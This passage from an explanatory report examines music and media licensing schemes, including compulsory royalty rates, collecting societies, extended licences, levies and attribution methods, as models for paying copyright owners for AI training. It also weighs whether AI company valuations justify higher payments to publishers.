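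The amount owed under the formula also depends heavily on what counts as revenue from music. When a service sells music together with another product, the percentage of label payments falls to 24.5% and the minimum mechanical royalty to 33 cents. In 2024 Spotify began treating its main subscription as a bundle of music and audiobooks, which reduced what it owed for songs. Music Business Worldwide calls bundling the biggest point of conflict since the last settlement. The problem would be worse for a general-purpose chatbot, because one subscription covers help with computer code, translation, tax questions and poetry, and someone would have to decide how much of the price to assign to each.

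The judges are now considering rates for 2028 to 2032. Publishers and songwriters want the greatest of 20% of revenue, 40% of what services pay labels, $2.40 per subscriber a month or $0.004 per play. Spotify, Apple, Google and Pandora want to keep the 2027 rates, and Amazon wants to cut the headline rate to 13.4%. In the previous round, Spotify and Pandora opened at 10.5% and the publishers at 20%. They settled on a rate rising from 15.1% to 15.35%, almost exactly halfway between the two offers. That is only one case, but it suggests that exaggerated opening demands can work when judges may choose their own figure, which they cannot do in final-offer arbitration.

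David Israelite, who heads the publishers' association, argues that songwriters should get at least 40% of what goes to labels and artists, "who get to negotiate their deals in a free market". In the $12 example, the song earns 28% as much as the recording. When a film uses a record, no official rate applies to the song or the recording, and the publisher and the label commonly receive equal fees. This suggests that the compulsory licence holds down the price of songs. The comparison is imperfect, because a film-maker who finds a recording too expensive can hire a band to record the song again, while a streaming service needs the recording that its customers want to hear. Labels also have more bargaining power in streaming, because a service can hardly launch without the catalogues of the three largest.

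Official rates can also arrive late. Litigation over the rates for 2018 to 2022 continued after that period ended, and services paid for 2021 and 2022 at older rates. Collectors only began processing corrections to those payments in September 2024. With a similar delay, an AI company that replaces its main model every few months could go through several models before it knew what it owed for training the first.

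### Royalties with no known owner

Until 2021, a streaming service that wanted to use the compulsory licence had to give notice for each song. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 replaced this with a blanket licence covering every song. It also created the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit that collects the royalties and looks for the songs' owners. Streaming services pay the MLC's running costs, which are not deducted from songwriters' royalties.

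In February 2021 the streaming services paid the MLC $424,384,787 in royalties that they had been holding because they could not identify the songs' owners, according to Billboard's *The MLC Receives Over $424M in Unmatched 'Black Box' Streaming Royalties*. The total has since fallen to $397 million. The MLC's *May 2026 Historical Royalties Update* (2026) reports that the collective had matched and paid out nearly $236 million of this, or 59%. Around $161 million from before 2021 still had no recipient after five years of work by an organisation with a legal mandate and a public database.

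Matching works better for recent streams. The collective processed $943.1 million in 2025 and initially matched 85% of it, a share that later rose to 90%, according to the MLC's *2025 Annual Royalty Recap*. In February 2026 it was still holding $614.9 million in royalties for streams since January 2021, for these reasons:

| Why the MLC had not paid | Amount | Share of all royalties processed since 2021 |
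|---|---|---|
| It could not match the recording to a registered song | $328.2m | 7.8% |
| It knew the song, but nobody had claimed part of it | $260.5m | 6.2% |
| An ownership dispute or legal hold blocked payment | $26.2m | 0.6% |

Any AI licensing scheme could face the problem in the second row, which better software for recognising works can't solve. For example, a song may have five writers, one of whom has never registered a share.

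The law lets the MLC divide unclaimed royalties among known owners after at least three years. The MLC plans to start in April 2027 with royalties from January 2021, according to its *Market Share Distributions*. Every song that earned money in a given month will receive a proportional share of that month's unclaimed royalties, with interest. A hit that earned 1% of the matched royalties will get 1% of the unclaimed ones, so money that obscure songwriters earned will go mostly to successful ones. The MLC has waited longer than it had to, and less than $7 million remains from January 2021, according to BMI's *Review Your Songs Today To See if You're Eligible for Royalties*. But publishers hold most of the votes on the MLC's board, and large publishers gain when it fails to match royalties to their owners.

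### Blanket licences from ASCAP and BMI

A radio station also needs permission to perform songs publicly, and it can't practically contact every songwriter. Two collecting societies, ASCAP and BMI, together represent most American songwriters. Each sells a blanket licence, which lets a station, bar or website play anything in the society's catalogue for one fee.

A society has to represent many songwriters to be useful, but that size also lets it overcharge. The Justice Department sued both societies, ASCAP and BMI, under antitrust law, and since 1941 each has operated under a consent decree, which is a court-enforced settlement. The decrees require them to license anyone who asks and to treat similar users alike. A user who applies can start playing the music before agreeing a price, and if talks fail, a federal court in New York sets a "reasonable" fee. Songwriters can still make their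 own deals with users.

In 2014 the court set the fee that Pandora, an internet radio service, owed ASCAP at 1.85% of revenue. ASCAP had asked for up to 3%, citing higher prices that some large publishers had obtained by withdrawing their online rights from ASCAP and negotiating directly with Pandora. The judge gave those deals little weight, partly because she thought the publishers had misused their market power. Publishers instead took the deals as evidence that regulation was keeping fees below the market price. The US Copyright Office's *Copyright and the Music Marketplace* found this view widespread among publishers and songwriters in 2015, while broadcasters and streaming services argued that they needed protection from monopoly.

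The Office also noted that users like a blanket licence because it covers so many works, but resent the bargaining power this gives the society. The same conflict could arise if the Internet Licensing Collective or a rival came to represent most of the web's publishers. AI companies would avoid millions of negotiations but face a single seller. A decree like ASCAP's could control the seller's prices without a statutory licence, since it binds only the society and leaves owners free to stay outside. But owners can use that freedom to charge more. Two smaller American societies, SESAC and GMR, operate without decrees, and GMR represents a small number of very successful songwriters.

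### Extended licences and copying levies in Europe

The Nordic countries have used extended collective licences since the 1960s, first for broadcasting and later for school photocopying and digital libraries. Norway's National Library has put most twentieth-century Norwegian books online for readers in Norway. It pays a collecting society for an extended licence, and an author or publisher can ask the library to remove a book. Without the extension, the library would have had to trace hundreds of thousands of owners, many of them heirs who did not know they owned any rights.

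This is good evidence that extended licences can make large collections available. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the library's licence covers one country, one buyer and one kind of work, and most living authors of such works belong to a society. Withdrawing a book also removes it from the library's website, but not from a model already trained on it.

European Union law would create further difficulties. Wolters Kluwer points out that a national extended licence is valid only in the country that creates it, so a developer working across Europe would need several. Such a licence also cannot override the text-and-data-mining exception, so an author who wanted payment would have to opt out of the exception but stay in the licence. A developer that had already signed direct deals might pay twice for the same works. Even so, collecting societies told EU governments that they preferred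 an extended licence to the other collective models.

Private-copying levies cover copying that nobody can observe. When home tape recorders became common, songwriters could not tell who was copying records at home, and few people would have wanted to be monitored there. West Germany responded in 1965 with a charge on recording equipment. Many European countries now charge manufacturers or importers for blank discs, phones and computers, and they pass the cost on to buyers through higher prices. Gervais and Finlay note that the money compensates composers, publishers and record labels. Collecting societies usually divide it using surveys, sales figures and radio plays.

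A levy is cheap to collect, but many of the people who pay it copy nothing. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that countries may not charge it indiscriminately on equipment sold to businesses, because businesses don't make private copies. In 2014 it ruled that a levy may not cover copies made from unlawful sources, because those copies remain illegal. A levy can also remain in place after the copying it compensates for has declined. People who stream music rarely copy it, but in many countries they still pay a levy on their phones.

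Supporters of a levy on AI companies can likewise argue that individual uses are hard to observe. Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten* that in November 2026 the German government backed a new right to payment from providers of generative AI services. But a few dozen developers are easier to audit than millions of households, so before resorting to estimates, a government could require them to record which works they copy.

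### Setting a price where no market exists

When American royalty judges set the price of a compulsory music licence, the law often requires them to choose the rate that a "willing buyer" and a "willing seller" would have agreed in the marketplace. This standard is less neutral than it sounds, because the compulsory licence prevents that market from existing and the judges have to imagine it.

In 1998 Congress gave non-interactive internet radio stations, whose listeners can't choose the songs, a statutory licence for recordings. Interactive services had to negotiate with labels. In 2002 an arbitration panel, CARP, became the first to recommend a rate. Both sides agreed that the panel should imagine a market without a compulsory licence, but they disagreed about who the sellers would be. The labels' trade association, RIAA, proposed a single seller like itself, while the stations proposed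 several competing collectives, each selling every recording. The panel rejected both proposals and assumed that the sellers would be individual record companies.

RIAA offered 26 contracts with internet stations as evidence of the market price. But when it negotiated them, the stations could use the statutory licence instead, and RIAA had no power to refuse. The panel noted that the contracts came from one collective seller and not from individual record companies. It called that difference "rather minor", because RIAA had negotiated in "the shadow" of the licence and so could not use monopoly power. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about monopoly, but the evidence was still circular, because the panel was being asked to base its decision on contracts that reflected what each side expected it to decide.

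Rates based on other evidence differed widely. RIAA asked for 0.4 cents each time one listener heard a song. The stations proposed 0.02 cents, a twentieth as much, based on what ordinary radio stations paid songwriters. Those payments were real prices, but for a different right, which ASCAP's and BMI's decrees already regulated.

In 2007 the new Copyright Royalty Board based the rate for internet radio on what interactive services paid record labels, adjusted for the differences between the two services. This avoided relying on contracts whose prices could have been influenced by the statutory licence. The result depended on the adjustment and on whether labels' prices in the interactive market were competitive. The rate rose from $0.0008 per listener per song for 2006 to $0.0019 for 2010. The board refused to let small stations pay a percentage of revenue, saying that it could not "guarantee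 a profitable business to every market entrant", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Royalty Rates for Digital Performance of Sound Recordings*.

A station with an average audience of 1,000, playing 15 songs an hour all year, serves about 131 million plays. At the 2010 rate it would owe about $250,000. If it earned $200,000 from advertising, the royalty would exceed its revenue, whereas a royalty of 10% of revenue would cost it $20,000. Stockment (2009), in *Internet Radio*, calculated that the new rates often approached or exceeded 100% of revenue, while the same board set royalties for cable and satellite radio at between 6% and 15%.

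Most stations avoided paying the full rate. SoundExchange, which collects the money for labels and performers, let stations earning up to $1.25 million a year pay 10% of their first $250,000 of revenue and 12% of the rest. Critics said the $1.25 million limit discouraged small stations from growing. By the time a federal appeal court upheld the per-play rates in 2009, Congress had passed two laws to help SoundExchange and the stations agree on alternatives. Pandora and many others took the lower rates.

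The official price therefore led to years of negotiation, although it was meant to make negotiation unnecessary. A statutory rate is the most that stations can be charged, and the parties can agree on less. Small stations needed SoundExchange's consent to pay a lower rate, which it gave under pressure from Congress. A fixed price per work for AI training could put start-ups in the same position, and charging a percentage of revenue instead would bring back the problem of bundled products.

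A public body setting prices for AI training would also have little evidence to work from. The 2002 panel complained that it was pricing a new right "with no established pricing history", even though it had 26 contracts for the exact use in question. For AI training, most contracts are secret, many also cover retrieval or settle a lawsuit, and companies signed them without knowing whether the law required permission.

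### Counting plays and measuring influence

All of these schemes except the copying levy can rely on some record of use. A streaming service logs each play, and the MLC looks up the song and pays its owners. Payment for AI retrieval can work in much the same way, because the AI system can log which articles it fetched for each answer.

A developer can list the songs it copied to train a model, but the list doesn't solve the attribution problem, which is that no one can tell from it how much each song affected the finished model or a particular output.

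In principle, one could measure a song's effect on a model by training the model again without it and comparing the results. Doing this for a million songs would take a million extra training runs. Removing one song would also usually change the model less than the random variation between two runs on identical data. The test also undervalues works that resemble each other. If 500 blues recordings all contain the same chord pattern, removing any one makes no difference, so each appears to be worth nothing, even though removing all 500 may leave the model unable to play the blues.

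The Shapley value, a method from game theory, shares credit more sensibly by averaging a work's effect over every possible combination of the other works. Three songs have eight combinations and 30 songs have more than a billion, so an exact calculation is impossible for a real training collection. Engineers instead use the model's internal numbers to estimate how an output would change if one training example counted slightly less. These estimates can be informative for small models, but nobody can check them properly for a large one, because that would require the retraining they are meant to avoid.

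Other tools compare a generated song with the songs in a catalogue and credit the closest matches. This is much cheaper, but it measures resemblance rather than influence. A generated song may sound like a track that the developer never copied because both follow the conventions of the same genre. Such a tool could still be a workable basis for dividing payments if owners agreed to it, as they accept surveys for copying levies, even though it would not measure what each owner had contributed.

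Works on the web are also much harder to identify than music tracks. Most of the more than 100 million tracks on streaming services have standard codes, yet the MLC at first failed to match 15% of the royalties it received in 2025. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose copies of the web many developers have used, collects more than two billion pages in a typical month. Web pages have no equivalent codes, and one page may contain an article, an agency photograph and a hundred readers' comments, all with different owners. A scheme for the whole web would almost certainly leave a larger share of its money unclaimed than the MLC does. Books and newspapers would be easier to handle because they have catalogues and known publishers.

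### Licences for AI music

Music companies have begun to license AI developers without a price set by a public body. STIM, the Swedish songwriters' society, launched a collective licence for AI music in September 2025. Its first customer was Songfox, a start-up that lets users make songs. The licence combines payment for training with a share of later revenue, and it requires the developer to use third-party software that traces generated music back to the songs it draws on. This tests the software in commercial use, but commercial use can't establish whether the tracing is accurate.

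In 2024, GEMA proposed a licence under which AI companies would pay songwriters and publishers 30% of their net income from generative products. Its most visible successes since then have been in court. In July 2026, about eight months after GEMA's victory over OpenAI, a Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, an American company whose system generates songs from written requests. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". Suno must disclose its profits from them, but the court has not settled damages and the ruling is not final, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), on the German music site laut.de.

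The court applied American law to training done in the United States and rejected Suno's fair use defence. It also found that Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). If the ruling survives an appeal, a developer that wants to do business in Germany can't count on avoiding GEMA by training elsewhere.

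The three major labels, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and its rival Udio in 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. The settlements included licences for new services. Udio agreed to keep generated songs inside its own platform, and Suno agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones and to restrict downloads. All three majors also licensed Klay, a smaller company. None of these deals had a public price.

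More deals followed in 2026. In September Suno announced a "strategic partnership" with the French music company Believe (Schwarzkopp, *Believe geht KI-Deal mit Suno ein*, 2026). In the same month Suno presented the sixth version of its model, which it says it trained only on licensed data. *Suno launcht neues Modell mit lizenzierten Daten* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) contrasts this with the earlier versions. By December the majors and the next-largest music companies had licences with several AI companies, according to *Der KI-Round-up* (Schwarzkopp, 2026).

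If Suno's description is accurate, a developer can build a commercial music generator without a compulsory licence. But licensing is unusually easy in music, because three companies control most popular recordings and a developer can get a large catalogue by signing a few contracts. No three companies control a similar share of the world's text or photographs. The labels also negotiated while suing, so these prices partly reflect what each side thought a court might decide.

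Labels and publishers oppose a statutory licence for AI mainly because they expect it to pay less than their own deals, according to Complete Music Update's *EU report says statutory licensing is the best way to balance copyright* (2025). The history of the two-cent rate supports that expectation. The same article suggests that many independent labels and musicians might earn more under a statutory licence even if AI companies paid less in total, because the private deals may heavily favour the majors. This is plausible, but nobody can test it while the contracts remain secret.

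The labels also obtained terms besides price. Because they could refuse to license their recordings, Warner could ask Suno to restrict downloads and Universal could insist that Udio keep generated songs off other services. Under a statutory licence, both developers could have paid the official rate and ignored those demands, unless Congress had written similar limits into the licence.

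## Whether high company valuations justify higher payments

Most AI licensing prices are secret, but the valuations of AI companies are widely reported. In November 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at more. Supporters of higher payments use such figures to argue that the companies can afford to pay, that the copied works must have contributed a great deal, or that it is unjust for the companies to keep the whole gain. These are separate claims. For example, a rich company can afford to pay a lot for works that are worth little to it.

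### What OpenAI and Anthropic are worth

OpenAI is still private, so its valuation is the price at which new investors bought in. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) relied on one unnamed source for the valuation. A month earlier, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) put the company's annualised revenue at nearly $70 billion.

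Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. It raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The price briefly reached $114.99, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion. The shares closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches technology companies, gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That fits the offer price, so the closing price would imply about $1.75 trillion.

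Annualised revenue, or "run-rate" revenue, is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) explains. For a fast-growing company, it exceeds the revenue reported in the accounts. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate was $80 billion at the end of October, but the company's prospectus reported revenue of $16.956 billion for July to September, a yearly rate of about $68 billion. The figures for February and May below come from Constellation Research's *Anthropic nears $1T valuation, releases Opus 4.8* (2026).

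| Company and month (2026) | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | $380bn | $14bn | 27 |
| Anthropic, May | $965bn | $47bn | 21 |
| Anthropic, November (offer price) | $1.5tn | $80bn (end of October) | 19 |
| OpenAI, November | $1.25tn | almost $70bn (start of October) | 18 |

### Whether the companies can afford to pay

In his June 2025 ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria rejected the idea that having to pay for works would stop AI development. He noted that the products were expected to earn "billions, even trillions, of dollars". If developers need copyrighted works as much as they say, he wrote, "they will figure out a way to compensate copyright holders for it".

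Large developers' finances are good evidence against the claim that payment would ruin them. Paying a thousand publishers ANI's asking price would take about 11% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which would be expensive but not ruinous. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors equals about eight days of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company with a high valuation can also raise cash by selling shares, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in November.

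But Chhabria's argument doesn't help set the price. A developer that gains $1 million from an archive won't willingly pay $5 million for it, however rich its shareholders are. Some sellers do charge large customers more. ASCAP, for example, charges many users a percentage of their revenue, but a large radio station usually also gets more value from the music, and a rich company that plays no music doesn't buy a licence.

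Ability to pay is a normal reason for taxing someone, and it could justify a levy on large AI companies. But it does not justify giving the money to copyright owners rather than hospitals. Nor does it justify charging a start-up with no revenue, which may be right that the payments would ruin it.

### Whether a valuation measures what the works contributed

Anya Schiffrin, who studies media policy at Columbia University, discussed how to price news for AI in a May 2024 article for Poynter, a journalism institute. She favoured estimating what a model would be "valued at with and without quality news". For answers about current events, she wrote, "one might argue that all the value is associated with quality news input".

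Comparing the model with and without news is the right approach, but a company's valuation covers only the version with news. Schiffrin reports that Haaris Mateen, a finance professor at the University of Houston, similarly said that technology companies' share prices may roughly indicate how investors value language models but provide no formula for the value of a news article.

The methods that don't use share prices have problems too. Publishers could charge what their articles cost to produce, but that would pay an inefficient newsroom more for the same story. Jeremy Gilbert of Northwestern University's journalism school also points out that newsrooms don't track their real costs. Publishers could instead charge for the advertising they expect to lose, but this measures the harm to the publisher rather than the benefit to the model.

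A valuation is a forecast of future profit from everything a company has, including its computing power, staff, software and customers. It often changes for reasons unrelated to copyrighted works. OpenAI lowered its target valuation from $1.4 trillion after a sell-off in AI shares, the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026). Anthropic's implied value fell by about $300 billion between its high and its close on the first day of trading. If news had accounted for a fixed 1% of that value, its contribution would have fallen by $3 billion. A commentator quoted by CBS News attributed the volatility to "wildly different opinions" about the company's profitability.

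Using the valuation to price data is also circular, because investors consider costs when they decide what a company is worth. Suppose a developer expects a yearly profit of $40 billion while paying nothing for works, and investors value it at 20 times that, or $800 billion. A government then imposes a yearly royalty of 5% of the valuation, which is $40 billion, the entire profit. Investors who expect the royalty will pay less for the company, and the valuation settles at $400 billion, with a royalty of $20 billion. The original valuation was twice as high because investors expected free data, so governments can't use it to work out what the data should cost. Nobody knows how far real investors have allowed for future licence fees.

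Other suppliers could make the same claim as copyright owners. Suppose a model is worth 100, in any currency, and could not exist without chips, engineers or electricity. Each supplier can truthfully say that the developer would lose 100 without it. If each asks for half, their claims total 150, which is more than the model is worth even before counting any claims from authors or publishers.

### Two publishers and one developer

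Chips and engineers are both indispensable, so adding up the value lost by removing each one overstates their combined contribution. The same method understates the contribution of newspapers when they can replace one another, as they often can. Suppose a model is worth 60 without news, 90 with either of two publishers, and 100 with both. News adds 40 in total, but removing either publisher loses only 10, so the method gives a total of 20.

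If the publishers negotiate separately, the developer can tell each one that it already has, or soon will have, a license from the other. Each publisher then splits only the 10 that its own work adds, and gets 5. If they negotiate together, the developer would lose the whole 40 by refusing, so an equal split gives the publishers 20 together, or 10 each.

The Shapley value gives a figure in between. It averages what each party adds across the six orders in which the developer, publisher A and publisher B can join. In three orders, A joins before the developer and adds nothing, because there is no model to improve. In one, A joins after the developer but before B and adds 30. In the other two, A joins last and adds 10. A's average is 50 divided by 6, or about 8.3, and B gets the same.

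| How the parties set the price | Each publisher | Both publishers | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate talks, splitting what each adds last | 5 | 10 | 90 |
| Shapley value | 8.3 | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| Joint talks, splitting the 40 equally | 10 | 20 | 80 |

The articles and the model are the same in every row. In this example, a law that makes publishers bargain jointly doubles their payment because the developer would lose more if the talks failed.

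Publishers can fairly say that news adds 40 and that they get only a quarter of that when they negotiate separately. The developer can reply that sellers who agree to withhold their goods together form a cartel, which is why American courts supervise ASCAP's prices. The Shapley value avoids both extremes, and its shares always add up to the total value, but it is a rule for dividing credit and doesn't predict what anyone would agree to pay.

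Joint bargaining can also lower the price. Suppose a music generator is worth 60 without two large song catalogues, 65 with one and 100 with both, because customers expect every famous song. Each catalogue adds 35 if its owner signs last. If the developer and the owner split that gain equally, separate deals pay the owners 17.5 each, or 35 in total. A joint deal adds 40, so the same split pays them only 20 in total. Owners whose works a developer needs in combination, which may include the major record labels, can therefore earn more by negotiating separately.

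The example also shows when a higher valuation should raise the payment. Suppose the developer builds a programming tool that uses no news and adds 100 to the model's value. The model is now worth 160 without news, 190 with one publisher and 200 with both. The valuation has doubled, but every payment to publishers in the table stays the same. If the developer had instead doubled the number of customers who come for answers about the news, the 40 that news adds might have doubled too, and publishers would have a good claim to higher payments.

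### The 2023 estimate of what Google and Meta owed

The best-known estimate of the dollar value that news adds concerns search and social media. Holder, Mateen and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Paying for News* that Google and Meta owed American publishers between $11.9 billion and $13.9 billion a year. Columbia Journalism Review compared this with the $300 million Google said it had spent through its news programme and the $600 million Meta said it had spent since 2018.

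Holder and colleagues wrote that the ideal method would be to show some users a version of Google or Facebook without news and measure the fall in profit. The platforms had not released the data for anything similar, so the researchers combined surveys with public financial figures.

For Facebook, they started with Meta's 2022 advertising revenue in the United States and Canada, which was about $53 billion. They attributed 59% of it to Facebook and 94% of that to the United States. From survey answers collected for an earlier study, they estimated that users spent 13.2% of their Facebook time on news. Multiplying these figures gives roughly $3.9 billion. The paper uses $3.8 billion, half of which is $1.9 billion, though one of its footnotes wrongly gives the product as $4.5 billion.

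For Google, Holder and colleagues started with American search advertising revenue of about $57 billion. A study by the Swiss consultancy FehrAdvice had estimated that 50% to 60% of searches were for information, as opposed to shopping or finding a particular site. It also put demand for news publishers' results within those searches at 70%. Using the 50% figure, Holder and colleagues attributed 35% of searches and about $21 billion of revenue to news. They assigned half of that revenue to publishers, giving a range of $10 billion to $12 billion.

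They justified the equal split with bargaining theory and older media licences. They also calculated the results for smaller shares:

| Publishers' share of news revenue | From Facebook | From Google |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.9bn | $10–12bn |
| 40% | $1.5bn | $8–9.5bn |
| 30% | $1.2bn | $6–7bn |

How the revenue is split matters less than how much of it depends on news. Google said that under 2% of searches were related to news and that it made no money on the vast majority of them (Tobitt, 2023, *Google and Meta could owe US news publishers $14bn a year*). Even if those searches earned as much as the average search, half the revenue from them would be only about $570 million. The $1.9 billion figure for Facebook also depends on the share assigned to news. Holder and colleagues mention a Canadian sample in which news made up 5.3% of interactions, and using that share would cut the figure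 to about $800 million.

Public Knowledge criticised the researchers for basing one assumption on another. The Swiss study, which news publishers had commissioned, treated every information search as involving news, although many lead to Wikipedia. Its 70% figure came from asking people whether they preferred search results with or without news, which doesn't measure how much revenue depends on news. If 70% of diners prefer a restaurant that serves bread, the bread doesn't bring in 70% of the restaurant's income. Public Knowledge also objected that advertisers often avoid news, so a search about a war probably earns Google less than one about a hotel.

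Schiffrin and Mateen, who produced the estimate with two others, replied in another article for Poynter (February 2024), pointing out that Google had neither defined a news search nor released data to support its 2% figure. Their complaint is fair, but it does not show that 35% is right, and only Google can narrow the very wide range between the two figures.

Google and Public Knowledge also complained that the estimate ignored the readers whom platforms send to publishers. Google put this traffic at more than 24 billion visits a month. Schiffrin and Mateen answered that one can reduce the estimate by half of what publishers earn from the visits, and publishers would still be massively underpaid. The method is sound. If Google gains $20 billion from news and publishers gain $6 billion from Google, an equal share of the combined $26 billion is $13 billion. Publishers already have $6 billion,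 so Google owes them $7 billion, which is the original $10 billion less half of $6 billion. But Schiffrin and Mateen did not estimate in their reply what the visits are worth, so their confidence seems premature.

To defend the equal split, Schiffrin and Mateen described a woman with a $2 million apartment whose neighbour owns one worth $4 million. Joined, the apartments would be worth $15 million, a gain of $9 million. Splitting the gain equally is reasonable because neither owner can get any of it without the other. But if the neighbour could equally well join his apartment to one on the other side, he could play the two sellers against each other, as the developer does with two publishers. The comparison fits publishers only if they bargain as a single group, which the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have allowed.

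American judges have been sceptical of the same shortcut in patent cases. In *VirnetX v. Cisco* (2014), a federal appeal court rejected expert evidence that used the mathematician John Nash's bargaining theory to start from an equal split. The theory yields equal shares under certain assumptions, but the expert had not shown that those assumptions fitted the parties. Public Knowledge makes a similar objection to the estimate for news, and adds that the examples supporting that estimate were traditional media licences from about 15 years earlier.

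When Meta blocked news in Canada, Facebook use did not noticeably fall. This is another reason to doubt the assumption by Holder and colleagues, who called news a "must-have" for platforms, that platforms would lose all the revenue associated with news if they didn't have it. People who can't read news on Facebook may look at their friends' photographs instead, and see the same number of advertisements. The assumption is more plausible for Google. Schiffrin and Mateen argue that its search engine would start to resemble Amazon without news.

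Schiffrin and Mateen consider their approach relevant to AI. AI companies have a weaker defence than Google in one respect, because they send publishers little traffic that could be subtracted from what they owe. Price (2026), in *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace*, reports that AI services supplied 0.04% of external referral traffic, and that OpenAI crawled about 1,700 pages for every visitor it sent to a publisher.

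The share of AI revenue that depends on news is as uncertain as it was for search. If it were 5% at OpenAI, publishers' half would be $1.75 billion a year. That happens to be what OpenAI would pay if each of the roughly 35 publishers that Price counts as OpenAI's partners received as much as News Corp's reported $50 million a year. Most of them surely receive far less, since People Inc., a large magazine publisher, gets at least $16 million. If the share were 0.5%, publishers' half would be only $175 million, and OpenAI might already be paying more than that.

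### Whether keeping the gain is unjust

Mateen, Tabakovic and colleagues (2023) ended a newspaper article about their estimate with a moral principle: "If you reap massive profits by using news content, you should pay for it." In Poynter (2023), Schiffrin and Mateen wrote that Google and Meta had "grown rich" by keeping down the cost of news. In both articles, the writers object to the platforms keeping a benefit that came from other people's work, regardless of that work's market price.

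Lawyers call a claim to recover such a benefit "unjust enrichment". Making money from someone else's work isn't enough, because people often do so lawfully. A hotel profits from a famous museum next door, and a novelist learns from the novels she borrows from a library. The claimant must show that the other side has no legal right to keep the benefit. If training is fair use, an AI company has that right, and the claim fails in court. Supporters can still argue that the law is unfair and that a legislature should change it, but they must then explain why AI companies should pay when the hotel and the novelist do not. The best reason is probably competition with the original works, which applies much more strongly to a chatbot that summarises today's paper than to a tool that writes computer code.

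Under American copyright law, a copyright owner can recover only the part of an infringer's profits that came from the infringement. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940), a studio had copied a play to make a film that earned a profit of about $588,000. The trial court gave the playwrights all of it. The appeal court cut their share to a fifth, because much of the film's success was due to its stars, its director and the studio's promotion, and the Supreme Court agreed. Nobody could calculate the share exactly, and the appeal judges deliberately chose a figure that favoured the playwrights.

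A similar approach would suit a developer that trained on pirated books, since a court can resolve doubts against a wrongdoer. The court would still start from the developer's profits rather than its valuation. A company worth $1 trillion may not have made a profit yet, and the profits its investors expect may never arrive.

Public Knowledge thinks that measuring platforms' unjust enrichment is the wrong approach to news policy. It would base support for journalism on the public's need for news instead, and has proposed a fund paid for by the dominant platforms. Nobody would then have to prove what each article earned for Google. The fund also wouldn't depend on the claim that publishers are owed the money, so a legislature could spend it on new local reporters and give nothing to the owners of old archives.

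### Revenue, profit or valuation as the royalty base

If a law does require payment, it needs a royalty base, which is the quantity that the percentage applies to. For Anthropic in 2026, a yearly royalty of 1% would have produced very different amounts depending on the base and the month:

| Month | 1% of valuation | 1% of annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| February | $3.8bn | $140m |
| May | $9.65bn | $470m |
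| November | $15bn | $800m |

Valuation and revenue both grew very quickly, and revenue grew faster. But revenue grows when customers buy more, whereas a valuation also rises when investors become more optimistic or interest rates fall. A royalty on valuation could exceed a young company's entire revenue. In February, for example, Anthropic's valuation was less than 30 times its annualised revenue, but a royalty of 4% of the valuation would have been $15.2 billion, more than its annualised revenue. Private companies also have no daily share price, so the royalty would depend on the terms of their latest fundraising, which they could partly control.

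In principle, profit measures economic value better than revenue does, because it is what remains after the other inputs have been paid for. Holder and colleagues agreed, but they used revenue because it is easier to measure and because they thought that showing news cost the platforms little. The second reason does not apply to AI, since generating an answer uses expensive computing power. If an answer brings in ten cents and costs seven to produce, a publisher entitled to half the revenue would get five cents, though the profit is only three.

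Companies have a lot of control over their profit, which is a problem if royalties are based on it. A developer can spend everything it earns on data centres and report no profit for years. The writer Art Buchwald's contract promised him a share of the net profit from *Coming to America*, one of the most successful films of 1988, but Paramount maintained that the film had made none and that it therefore owed him nothing. A royalty on revenue is much harder to avoid, which is why most music licences use one, but a company must pay it even when it is losing money.

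Patent cases show the risk of applying a royalty to all of a company's revenue. When a patent covers one small part of a valuable product, American courts generally let its owner base damages on the whole product only if the patented feature is what makes customers buy it. In *Uniloc v. Microsoft* (2011), the patent covered a method of checking that a copy of software was genuine. A jury awarded $388 million after hearing that the products had earned Microsoft about $19 billion, a figure that makes almost any award look modest. The appeal court ordered a new trial on damages because disclosing that revenue "cannot help but skew the damages horizon for the jury". A valuation of $1.25 trillion could have the same effect on a legislator or an arbitrator.

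The same court qualified this rule in *Ericsson v. D-Link* (2014), acknowledging that real licences often use the price of the whole product, and that a low enough rate can make up for a base that is too broad. For example, 10% of $1 billion and 0.2% of $50 billion are both $100 million. But mistakes in the rate cost more on a larger base. An error of half a percentage point on OpenAI's $70 billion would shift $350 million a year, before accounting for how much of it the company would pass on to users.

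A royalty for retrieval can be limited to the revenue from answers that used news, though the developer would still have to estimate what share of its subscription fees those answers account for. Training affects everything a model does, so it has no separate stream of revenue, and a tribunal would have to apply a small percentage to a broad revenue base.

Copyright owners who want to gain from a rising valuation can ask for shares instead of cash. The major record labels did this with Spotify, and Warner sold its stake for $504 million in 2018. Shares let owners benefit if the company does as well as investors hope, without anyone having to decide how much of its value came from the works. But owners also bear the loss if the company does worse, which many authors and small publishers could not afford.

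## Proposals for a statutory licence to train AI

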